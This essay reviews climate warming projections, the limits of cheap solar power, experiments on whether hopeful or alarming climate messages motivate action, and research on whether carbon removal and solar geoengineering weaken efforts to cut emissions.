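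Cheaper solar power may affect politics as much as emissions. By Sunstein's figures, the Kyoto treaty would have cost the United States far more than it gained, which made it easy to refuse. But a country that replaces an old coal plant with cheaper solar power saves money even if no other country acts. Forecasters mostly missed this change. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) quotes Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, as saying that solar power had grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago.

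### What cheap electricity does not solve

Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use directly. The rest is mostly fuel burned in engines, boilers and furnaces. Cars and home heating can switch to electricity with equipment already on sale, but long-haul aircraft and cargo ships are much harder to power with batteries. Making cement releases CO₂ from the limestone itself, even in a kiln that runs on clean energy. Solar power also needs storage or backup for nights and winter, so the price of the panels understates the cost of a grid that relies heavily on it.

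Nearly 30% of greenhouse gas emissions don't come from fossil fuels, and cheap solar panels don't reduce emissions from cattle, rice fields or clearing forests. Methane, which comes from farms and waste as well as gas wells, rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023, according to Climate Action Tracker.

Existing coal plants are another obstacle. Their owners have already paid to build them and only have to cover fuel and upkeep, so new solar power must be very cheap to drive them out of business. A country whose energy demand is growing quickly can install record amounts of solar power and still burn more coal, as India does.

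### Why each tenth of a degree counts

CO₂ stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends roughly on the total amount ever emitted. UNEP estimates that five more years at the current rate would release about 200 billion tonnes and add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Avoiding those emissions would lower the peak by that amount whether the world was heading for 1.6°C or 2.7°C. Lower yearly emissions still add to the total, so they only slow the warming. Stopping it requires net CO₂ emissions to reach zero.

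Harm also rises with temperature. The IPCC expects 1.5°C of warming to destroy 70 to 90% of tropical coral reefs, and 2°C to destroy more than 99%. About 14% of people would face a severe heatwave at least once every five years at 1.5°C, compared with 37% at 2°C. The 1.5°C limit is a target diplomats chose, not a physical threshold, so each additional tenth of a degree would still do harm after the target is missed.

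Each additional tenth of a degree of warming probably does more damage than the one before. Economists often assume that damage grows with the square of the warming. On that assumption, holding warming to 2.6°C instead of 2.7°C prevents about 70% more damage than holding it to 1.5°C instead of 1.6°C, because 2.7² − 2.6² is 0.53 while 1.6² − 1.5² is 0.31. The square is a convenient guess, but as long as damage rises faster as warming increases, past failure to limit warming makes further effort more valuable.

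Some places and systems don't follow this smooth pattern. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if the temperature stops rising. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the most likely tipping point for the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets at about 1.5°C, with a range from around 1°C to 3°C. The melting would take centuries or longer, but it would eventually raise the sea by several metres. A lower global average temperature in 2100 is little comfort to people on some low-lying islands, where "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to a UN report described by Health Policy Watch.

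Tipping points would make effort useless only if we knew we had passed the ones that matter. If an ice sheet's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1°C and 3°C of warming, each extra tenth of a degree in that range adds five percentage points to the chance of crossing it, so the expected harm rises steadily. However, crossing a threshold may be permanent, so cooling the planet later is a poor substitute for preventing the warming.

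In most models, the temperature stays roughly level for decades once net CO₂ emissions reach zero. This is evidence against a more extreme version of the objection, that natural feedbacks will soon drive warming by themselves. Thawing permafrost and burning forests release greenhouse gases, and TRT World's *World headed for 2.6°C warming as countries miss climate goals* (2025) reports research finding that climate change has weakened the absorption of CO₂ by land and oceans by about 15% over a decade. The known feedbacks make every target harder to meet but do not put the outcome beyond human control.

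Uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂ in the air, is a better reason to distrust the reassuring figures. The IPCC puts sensitivity at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If the true value is 4°C, crude scaling raises a projection of 2.7°C to 3.6°C, which was Climate Action Tracker's estimate in 2015. (The difference by 2100 would be smaller, because the oceans delay some of the warming.) A high sensitivity could therefore cancel much of what a decade of policy and technology gained. The work would still have been worth doing, because warming would have been even greater without it.

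### Does progress continue by itself?

The case for relying on momentum is stronger than it was in 2015. Clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. Between 2016 and 2025, 40 countries significantly cut their fossil emissions while their economies grew, up from 22 in the previous decade. American emissions are expected to fall by 1.3% in 2026, even though the president calls climate change a hoax.

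But they rose by 133 million tonnes the year before, more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and Climate Action Tracker says Canada and New Zealand are also rolling back their climate policies. Warming projections have not kept falling over the past five years, which suggests that technology alone is not yet enough to lower them despite these reversals. The Global Carbon Budget team expects that even a faster rollout of clean technology would offset only 64 to 79% of the emissions from growing energy demand up to 2028.

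Momentum may well prevent a return to the 2015 path, but it falls far short of what the Paris goal requires. On the lowest path that UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100 with the help of a huge and uncertain amount of carbon removal. Emissions would have to fall 18% below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' current pledges, even if fully met, would cut them by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. Waiting makes the later cuts steeper, which is a reason for urgency whether or not one feels hopeful.

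COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ran two days over and ended without an overall agreement. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the final draft, which acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

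Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the COP31 pact. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group of countries blocking any language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and note that many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on money. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News, in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels before the EU objected to wording on trade.

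The failed text would not have capped anyone's emissions, so its loss probably changes the projections very little. Countries did agree on 36 narrower items, and about 80 countries signed up outside the negotiations to a global target of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). A willing group can act without waiting for the rest, as two dozen countries did at Montreal in 1987. But the electrification pledge has no penalty like the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. The closest equivalent is the EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, which many developing countries at Antalya criticised as unfair.

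## Experiments on hopeful and alarming climate messages

Projected warming for 2100 has fallen since the Paris Agreement, but countries' pledges are still far too weak to meet its goal. A campaigner could therefore truthfully lead with a hopeful message or an alarming one. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on which kind makes people do more about climate change. A single message of either kind rarely changes much, and the effects are smaller than advocates of either approach expected. How much people do seems to depend more on what they are hopeful about than on how hopeful they are.

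### Why either message might work or backfire

Hope could lead to action because few people work on a problem they think is hopeless. Someone who learns that countries can cut their emissions may start to believe that effort makes a difference. But the same news may make the danger seem smaller and give them less reason to act. Alarm could also encourage or discourage action, by convincing people that a threat is serious or that it is too big for them to affect. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes an active debate between scholars who warn that frightening messages leave people feeling helpless and others who worry about a false sense of security.

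A theory from health psychology makes these predictions compatible. According to Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, people who hear about a danger first judge how serious it is. They ignore it if it seems minor. Otherwise, they consider whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger; if not, they try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the experts exaggerate.

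Witte's theory does not specify a formula, but a crude one shows why hopeful messages might do little to motivate people. If motivation equals perceived threat times perceived efficacy, each rated from 0 to 10, a person who rates the threat at 8 and efficacy at 3 has a motivation of 24. If good news raises her efficacy rating to 4 but lowers her threat rating to 6, her motivation is still 24. An experiment that measured only her willingness to act would find no effect, even though the news changed both beliefs.

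Outside climate research, the evidence that fear paralyses people is weak. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of frightening messages with more than 27,000 participants. They found that the messages had a fairly small positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (*d* = 0.29), and found no conditions in which the messages backfired. But most of these studies were about health, where people can often remove much of the danger themselves, for example by getting vaccinated. No one can do that alone with climate change, so fear may still paralyse people there.

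### News of progress

Global carbon emissions temporarily stopped growing in 2014, without a recession to explain it. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, used this news to test whether messages about progress motivate people. They gave 431 participants an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the pace of progress in cutting emissions. Readers of the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves and felt less distressed than readers of the pessimistic one. They were also less motivated to help reduce climate change, as critics of hopeful messages predict. Supporters of such messages expect them to increase people's sense of efficacy, but the optimistic message did not do so.

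The difference in motivation was between the optimistic and pessimistic messages, so it could come from bad news raising motivation as much as from good news lowering it. The good news was that the world's emissions had levelled off, which doesn't tell readers what they or people like them could do next, so it is not very surprising that their sense of efficacy stayed the same.

In three studies published in 2020, Brandi Morris and colleagues compared climate appeals that ended optimistically with ones that ended pessimistically. The pessimistic endings aroused stronger emotion. They also made climate change seem riskier in two of the studies, and in the third they strengthened people's belief that their own actions matter. We would expect the opposite of that last result if gloom made people feel helpless. But these were effects on beliefs, and people who believe their actions matter do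 not always act.

Other experiments have found no difference, or the reverse. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, about 880 people read a climate scientist's views in an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral version. Average risk perception in the three groups was 4.80, 4.86 and 4.76, so the averages differed by less than a tenth of the typical spread among individuals. The scientist's tone also did not significantly affect his credibility or people's willingness to act. With fewer than 300 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about *d* = 0.2, but it is good evidence against a large one. By contrast, *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* reports that optimistic messages made people act in more environmentally friendly ways during the experiment.

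*Interindividual differences in environmentally relevant positive trait affect impacts sustainable behavior* lists earlier experiments in which hopeful messages increased willingness to act, had no effect, lowered perceived risk, or caused anger and resentment. Results for frightening messages are similarly mixed, so anyone can find a study to support their preferred message. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise from small samples, but some arises because researchers use "hope" for quite different beliefs.

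### What people are hopeful about

In April 2013, researchers from Yale and George Mason universities asked Americans who accepted that global warming was happening what, if anything, made them hopeful that it could be reduced. The most common answer, from 17% of those who replied, was that they were not hopeful. Another 16% mentioned people making an effort, and 15% mentioned growing awareness. When asked what made them doubtful, 25% said people don't care enough or have other priorities, 18% mentioned greed or money, and 6% said it was too late.

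The researchers turned these answers into a questionnaire, which 1,310 people completed that December. It distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. Constructive hope is the belief that people will deal with the problem, for example that "humanity will rise to the occasion". False hope is the belief that there is no need to worry because something else, such as God, nature or technology, will deal with it. Constructive doubt is the suspicion that people won't do enough, and fatalistic doubt is the belief that nothing they do could work.

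Support for climate policy rose slightly with constructive hope (*r* = 0.22) and constructive doubt (0.20), and fell much more sharply with false hope (−0.44) and fatalistic doubt (−0.40). The pattern was much the same for intentions to take political action, such as writing to officials. False hope and fatalistic doubt also tended to occur in the same people (*r* = 0.64). Although one is hopeful and the other despairing, both imply that human effort makes no difference, as outcome optimism and fatalism do.

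Constructive hope differs from conditional optimism because it includes a prediction that people will do the work. A conditional optimist who expects people to fail could easily score low on constructive hope and high on constructive doubt. In the survey, constructive hope was more strongly linked to political intentions among people who had more constructive doubt. So the people most ready to act believed that humanity could rise to the occasion but worried that it was failing to do so.

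One weakness of these correlations is how false hope was measured. One of the statements used was that we don't need to worry about global warming because nature will take care of it. People who agree with that see no problem to solve, so they naturally oppose policies to solve it. The results held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and political ideology, but correlations can't establish that changing someone's kind of hope would change what that person does.

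The same distinction appears in a much larger body of research. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, a term that covers action, intentions, support for policy and seeking information. ("Hopium" is a blend of hope and opium, for hope that sedates.) Across the studies that measured hope, it had a weak positive correlation with engagement (*r* = 0.18), but this average hid a wide range:

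| What people were hopeful about | Correlation with engagement (*r*) |
|---|---|
| Taking action, alone or with others | 0.40 |
| A climate message they had just received | 0.26 |
| A goal or solution for society | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 0.13 |
| Climate change being no real problem, or solving itself | −0.40 |

A question such as "Are you hopeful about climate change?" is therefore close to useless for predicting what someone will do, because it groups together people at the top and bottom of this table. But hope about taking action may partly result from acting, as it may have for the antinuclear activists of the 1980s. The studies in the review that measured hope without trying to change it all measured engagement at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

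### What hopeful messages achieve

Experiments avoid that problem, and they find smaller effects. Of the 46 studies, 24 tried to raise people's hope and then measured engagement. On average, hope raised engagement by *d* = 0.08, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more engaged than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if hope had no effect.

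The most common hopeful messages aimed to show that society can deal with climate change, for instance by presenting new policies, solar panels or pictures of climate marches. Across 12 tests, their average effect was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Messages about what the reader could personally achieve had a larger average effect, 0.18, but there were only two of them and the result was borderline. One of the two told people that a government agency was likely to take ordinary citizens' comments into account.

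The largest effect, 0.49, came from two programmes in which people spent much longer on the subject, through a training course or a computer simulation. These appear to be the same two studies that had no control group and compared participants before and after. People who sign up for a climate course may well have become more engaged anyway, so the true effect is probably smaller. Weeks of training could still plausibly have a larger effect than a page of text.

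One type of message, which described how present conditions could continue if people acted on climate change, seemed to reduce engagement by 0.18. But the studies compared these messages with ones about the severe harm that would follow if people did not act, so the result could equally mean that warnings motivate people. Hornsey and Fielding's experiment has the same ambiguity.

The average effect may be tiny because the messages raised hope by only 0.31. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.18 between hope and engagement gives an expected effect of about 0.06, close to the 0.08 that the experiments found. If this explanation is right, hope does motivate people, and researchers need better ways to produce it.

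However, the review also contains evidence against that explanation. If hope increased engagement, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. They did, but the relationship disappeared when one extreme study was excluded. The successful messages may have worked for other reasons, such as giving people something specific to do, and raised hope only as a by-product. Van Zomeren's *Does it help to hope for a better world* describes three experiments on more than 1,000 Americans in which a more hopeful text about climate change made readers more hopeful but did little for their willingness to take part in collective action.

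These findings don't support the fear that hopeful messages generally make people complacent. Geiger and colleagues found no overall decline in engagement, and they named only denial of the problem and the ambiguous messages about present conditions as possible exceptions. But results varied widely between experiments, so some hopeful messages may well reduce engagement even if the average effect is slightly positive.

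### Trials with tens of thousands of people

Small studies with different participants, messages and outcomes are hard to compare, so researchers have started to run megastudies, which test many messages at once on the same outcomes.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from a literary text. The message designed to provoke negative emotions produced the largest increase in people's stated willingness to share climate information on social media, at 12.1%. Other approaches produced the largest increases in belief in climate change and support for policy, but these were much smaller, at 2.3 and 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

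Participants could also do a tedious task to plant trees. On each page of 60 numbers, they had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree per completed page, up to eight. No message made people complete more pages than the control group, and four seemed to make them complete fewer, including the one that provoked negative emotions.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that alarm leads people to talk rather than act. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and people have limited patience for online surveys. When the researchers adjusted for the time each message took, five of the 11 increased tree planting. Some negative effects remained, so time probably explains only part of the drop.

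In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) tested the same 11 messages on 3,055 people in six countries, who then made 24 choices between resting and clicking on boxes as fast as they could. Both options took ten seconds, so resting saved no time. Clicking earned more money for charity. In half of the choices the money went to a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and in the other half it went to one that feeds hungry people. Comparing the two charities showed whether a message made people more willing to work for the climate in particular.

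After the message that provoked negative emotions, people chose to work for the climate charity about 3 percentage points more often, relative to the food charity, than the control group did. So the alarming message apparently had the opposite effect here from the one it had on tree planting. But Cutler and colleagues also modelled people's choices, with an equation that amounts to

*V* = *R* − *K* × *E*

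where *V* is how much an option is worth to someone, *R* is the reward, *E* is the effort and *K* is how much effort puts that person off. A message that raised motivation for the climate should lower *K* for the climate charity relative to the food charity. Four of the 11 messages did this, and the alarming one was not among them.

The 3-point effect is also statistically shaky. The team tested each of the 11 messages separately, so even if none had worked, there would have been roughly a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The team also excluded nearly half of those who reached the task, mostly because they misunderstood the instructions or missed too many choices. The two studies provide little evidence that alarm makes people work less, and not much more evidence that it makes them work harder.

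The strongest evidence for a hopeful message comes from *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, in which Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in passing the 2022 US climate law, and told people that taking action would make them happier and bring them closer to others. It also asked them to write about their own experiences of this kind. Compared with a control group that watched a video about tying knots, it raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points (*d* = 0.30) and political advocacy by 6 points (*d* = 0.16).

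The public advocacy score averaged four measures: signing up for a newsletter, sharing a video, committing to talk about climate change, and committing to attend a march. The 10-point difference therefore does not mean that an extra tenth of the participants became activists. Still, the effect (*d* = 0.30) is nearly four times the average effect of hopeful messages in the 2023 review.

Another message paired frightening predictions about storms, drought and heat with the injustice of who would suffer, and with possible solutions. Witte's model suggests that combining threat with efficacy should work well, but this message had less effect than the one about successful campaigns. Because the two messages differed in many ways besides their use of fear or hope, comparing them does not show which emotion works better. In follow-up studies, Goldwert and colleagues tested the two parts of the campaign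 message separately. Neither efficacy nor the promise of good feelings worked as well alone as they did together.

Alarm also appeared in other successful messages. One of the best urged people to protect America's "sacred natural monuments" from pollution "before it is too late". It did not differ significantly from the campaign message on public or political advocacy, and it raised donations the most. It also raised financial advocacy among Republicans, who hardly responded to most of the other messages. Hope and alarm are only two of the features that make a message persuasive, and others may matter more.

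Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, which tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none raised donations to environmental causes. The journal accepted the study's plan before the results were in, so it could not favour exciting findings, which makes this a particularly credible estimate of what a short message can do. The team had also tried to replicate three highly cited strategies in five smaller studies, and found only limited evidence that they were persuasive.

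### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing news of progress with evidence that people can act. Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message reported that emissions had levelled off, for reasons that had nothing to do with the reader. Such a message makes the danger look smaller without suggesting that the reader can do anything about it. The successful message in Goldwert's trial also reported progress, but it credited campaigners whom the reader could join, which gave people a part to play and didn't suggest that the problem was solving itself. This explanation fits the evidence well, though nobody seems to have tested it by giving people the same good news with and without the credit to campaigners.

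Collective efficacy should matter more for collective action than for private choices, because a march needs other marchers, while people can eat less beef without anyone's help. Goldwert's trial offers some support for this. The message about successful campaigns was the most effective at increasing public advocacy, while commitments to fly less and eat less beef rose most after a message about what climate change would cost people's own households. But the campaign message did nearly as well on those private commitments, and the 2023 review found no reliable difference between private and public action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* also reports that drawing people's attention to their private behaviour, by showing them their own carbon footprint, did not change what they did.

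Most experiments measure what people say they will do, which is easier to change than what they do. In Goldwert's control group, which saw only the video about knots, 65% committed to attending climate marches. If anything like that share of Americans went, the marches would be the largest demonstrations in history. Only 19% signed a petition that they could sign on the spot. In the 2023 review, only five of the 46 studies observed real behaviour, so the review provides weak evidence that intentions and behaviour respond similarly.

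Even when these experiments measure real behaviour, it usually requires little sacrifice. Goldwert's participants donated money that the researchers had given them, and some messages raised the amount. The message that presented climate action as patriotic also raised the share who wrote to their representative from 41% to roughly 47%, and the researchers delivered the letters. These results are useful, but Voelkel's messages did not raise donations at all, which suggests that a short message is unlikely to make people give up much.

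The biggest gap in the evidence is probably how long the effects last. Of the 24 experiments in the 2023 review, 21 measured engagement only immediately after the message. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later and found no differences between any of the groups and the control group, but only about a quarter replied. The remaining sample of roughly 450 people per message should have been enough to detect the original effect of 0.30 if it had lasted in full, but not necessarily an effect half that size. So the effect probably faded at least partly within two weeks, unless the people who replied were unusual.

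The effects of hope and alarm may also last for different lengths of time. Fear can get someone to a first meeting, while hope may keep them coming for years. Or a long run of good news may slowly persuade people that others are dealing with the problem, as the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests apparently did. Campaigns depend on both processes, but a fifteen-minute experiment can't detect either.

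### The argument over climate doom

The public dispute is fiercer than the evidence justifies. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Our World in Data, argued in her 2024 book *Not the End of the World* that predictions of doom are often wrong and leave people feeling powerless. As a student she was convinced that she had no future, but she changed her mind after looking at long-run data on poverty, pollution and energy. The climate scientist Michael Mann has made the related argument that fatalism now helps the fossil fuel industry much as denial used to.

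On the other side, Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she did not want its members' hope. "I want you to panic," she said. A few weeks later, the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New York Times* that it was time to panic. He argued that complacency was a much bigger problem than fatalism, and that fear had mobilised people before. Some critics of Ritchie's book say that, in her optimism, she pays too little attention to political opposition to climate policy.

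The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ritchie has adopted Romer's distinction between complacent and conditional optimism, and argues for the conditional kind. Thunberg presumably wanted her audience to panic because she thought they could still do something about the danger. Neither thinks the outcome is settled. They disagree mainly about which mistaken belief is more common and how frightening messages affect people.

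Surveys give conflicting impressions of how common fatalism is. Only 6% of the doubts that Americans gave in 2013 were about it being too late, but in a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Asking people whether they agree with a blunt statement, as in the second survey, usually produces higher figures than asking for reasons in their own words, and young people may be gloomier than their parents. Someone can also agree that humanity is doomed without having given up. Indifference looks like a bigger problem than fatalism among American adults, but Ritchie may be right about many of the young people she writes for.

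The experiments give some support to each side's view of frightening messages. Fatalists engage less with climate politics, as Ritchie would expect, but there is little evidence that alarming messages turn people into fatalists. In the studies by Hornsey and Fielding and by Morris and colleagues, gloomier messages did somewhat better than optimistic ones. The 12.1% rise in willingness to share information also gives Thunberg's side some support, though sharing information falls far short of the emergency response she was asking for.

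Ritchie's charts of falling solar prices and slowing emissions carry a risk she might not expect, because they resemble the kind of good news that failed in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. They would probably work better alongside an account of who brought those changes about and what remains to be done. That would also be a more accurate history of solar power than a price chart alone. Because the effects in these experiments are so small, neither side would lose much by giving people the bad news and the good news together.

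This research also covers a fairly narrow group of people, mostly students or members of the public who had some concern about climate change but did little about it. Only one of the 46 studies in the 2023 review looked at committed activists, and too few looked at other groups to show how political leaders or businesspeople respond. A minister deciding whether to fund a power grid, or an engineer choosing what to work on for the next ten years, may react to hope and alarm quite differently from someone filling in an online survey.

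## Carbon removal and solar geoengineering: whether a possible fix weakens effort

The climate messages in those experiments were mostly about cutting emissions. Carbon removal and solar geoengineering offer another kind of hope, because they might limit warming even if emissions fall too slowly. Critics worry that people who expect such a fix later will cut emissions less now. Experiments suggest that most of the public doesn't react this way. The worry is better founded for governments and firms, because many scenarios for meeting climate targets already depend on removals that may never happen.

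Carbon dioxide removal means taking CO₂ out of the air and storing it durably, for example by planting forests or by capturing the gas with machines and pumping it underground. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, estimate that people remove 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5% of what they emit. Well-established methods, mostly involving forests and soils, account for 99.9% of this, and newer methods account for the remaining 2 million tonnes or so.

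Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would imitate volcanic eruptions by adding reflective particles to the stratosphere. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo threw about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, which cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites an estimate that delivering the particles at full scale would cost $10 billion to $20 billion a year, a small fraction of the cost of replacing fossil fuels. But the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while CO₂ stays in the air for centuries. If governments stopped spraying, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without it, which researchers call a termination shock.

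### From insurance to climate policy

The idea of moral hazard comes from insurance. As Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo explain in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), owners who insure a building against fire have less reason to prevent one, because the insurer will bear most of the loss. The legal scholar Albert Lin applied this to the climate in 2013, comparing geoengineering research to an insurance policy, the government to the insurer and the public to the insured. The comparison is imperfect because insurers promise to pay, but nobody can promise that geoengineering will work. Climate policy researchers also call the problem mitigation deterrence, meaning that the prospect of another remedy reduces or delays emissions cuts.

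In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about cars. The US government had begun to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in the 1960s. Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded by driving more dangerously, which cancelled virtually all of the benefit and shifted some deaths from people in cars to pedestrians. Later research has mostly found a much weaker response. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, for example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives overall, with no significant sign that wearing them made people drive more dangerously.

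Moral hazard therefore makes a safety measure useless only if people give up as much safety as they gained. If seat belts would prevent 100 deaths but more careless driving causes 20, seat belts still save 80 lives.

### How people respond to a possible fix

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues gave American adults information about different forms of carbon removal. The study had 984 participants. Some of the information made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. According to a University of Chicago account, the link between feeling less threatened and supporting policy less appeared across the political spectrum and was strongest among conservatives. The researchers controlled what people read but not how threatened they felt, so the evidence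 that feeling less threatened lowered support is correlational.

Four members of that team later ran two more experiments, described in University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022). One tested a message about carbon removal alone. The other used four groups to test information about removal and about the harm from climate change, separately and together. This time the effects were very small or absent. Sol Hart, one of the four, concluded that communicators should not worry much about mentioning carbon removal. His conclusion is fairly persuasive because these researchers had previously found the effect.

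Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave Germans €10 each and let them buy carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, at €1 per 50 kilograms of CO₂. People who had read a basic text about climate change bought 4.00 offsets on average. Those who also read about aerosol injection bought 4.59, and those who instead read more about future climate change bought 4.22.

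None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjusting for education, attitudes and other factors, Merk et al. estimated that learning about aerosol injection led to a statistically significant increase in purchases of about 0.8 offsets. But they asked about some of those attitudes, such as feeling morally obliged to cut emissions, after people had read the texts. If the text about aerosols changed those attitudes, adjusting for them could distort the estimate. They also excluded nearly half of the people who finished, mostly for going too fast, which left 658. The experiment is good evidence against a large fall in effort, but only weak evidence of a rise.

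A rise would still make sense, because the prospect of a drastic remedy can signal that a problem is serious. Of the people who read about aerosol injection, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But those who were no more alarmed also bought more offsets. Merk et al. suspect that people wanted to prevent the technology from ever being needed.

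Other experiments have found increased support for mitigation or no clear effect. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) surveyed Americans for *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* and found that those who learned about solar geoengineering were more likely to support a national carbon tax. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a stricter test on 2,284 Americans, hiding their interest in the climate by including texts on abortion and gene editing. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence they had earned. Of those who read about solar geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about ordinary emissions cuts and 14.8% of those who read nothing about the climate. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than five percentage points, but a drop of that size would mean losing a third of the donors, so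 a modest moral hazard remains possible.

In April 2024, researchers surveyed 2,509 Americans and gave some of them a balanced account of aerosol injection. Reading it did not significantly change average support for emissions cuts. But readers became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large cuts (by 0.14 standard deviations). They also became more inclined to think that failing to cut emissions would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies (by about 0.2 standard deviations).

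These reassuring results depend on how the text describes the technology. In a 2019 experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, support for emissions cuts fell among Americans who read that solar geoengineering would mean people "wouldn't have to do much more". A more cautious description had less effect. Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner found a similar pattern in a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people, published as *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* (2024). Messages about carbon removal or solar geoengineering made almost no difference to support for an American environmental group, except when the messenger or the wording was extreme.

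### Governments and firms

Survey respondents who read about aerosol injection gain little from delaying emissions cuts, but an oil company could gain years of sales and a minister could avoid an unpopular tax. Both would probably choose a more hopeful description of the technology over a balanced one. Wagner says in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

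Expectations about the public may also affect policy. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate disaster game in which people playing citizens showed no moral hazard, but people playing policymakers partly expected them to show it. A government could therefore withhold a useful technology because it wrongly fears that the public will make less effort.

Hartzmark and Shue modelled how the prospect of geoengineering affects an economy before anyone uses it. They estimate that it raises the value of fossil fuel firms by 6.5% and lowers the optimal carbon tax by about 3.4%. A lower carbon price also reduces the reward for inventing ways to remove carbon. In their main scenario, governments' use of geoengineering holds back research on removal until CO₂ reaches 706 parts per million, compared with 427 at the model's start. These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, not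 from observing investors or governments.

*Beyond doing both* (Markusson et al.) cites research suggesting that mitigation deterrence could push warming 0.3 to 1.5°C above the 1.5°C limit. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions, because nobody can observe how much governments would have cut emissions if they had never heard of carbon removal.

### Counting on future removals

The effect is easier to see in emissions scenarios. Researchers often use computer models to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, and most of these models let a tonne of CO₂ removed late in the century replace a tonne cut today. The models also give future costs less weight than present ones, which makes waiting look cheaper.

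Grant et al. (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, calculated how the availability of carbon removal affects the pace of emissions cuts under a 1.75°C target. With removal available and costs discounted at 5% a year, CO₂ emissions fall by 2.9% a year in the 2020s, to 28.6 billion tonnes in 2030. Without it, they fall by 10.9% a year, to 12.1 billion tonnes. The faster cuts would have meant adding 1,000 gigawatts of renewable power a year by the mid-2020s, four times the 2020 rate, according to Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall twice as fast in case negative emissions fail*.

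The world has followed neither path. Emissions would have to fall by roughly 10% a year from 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 to reach even the 28.6 billion by 2030.

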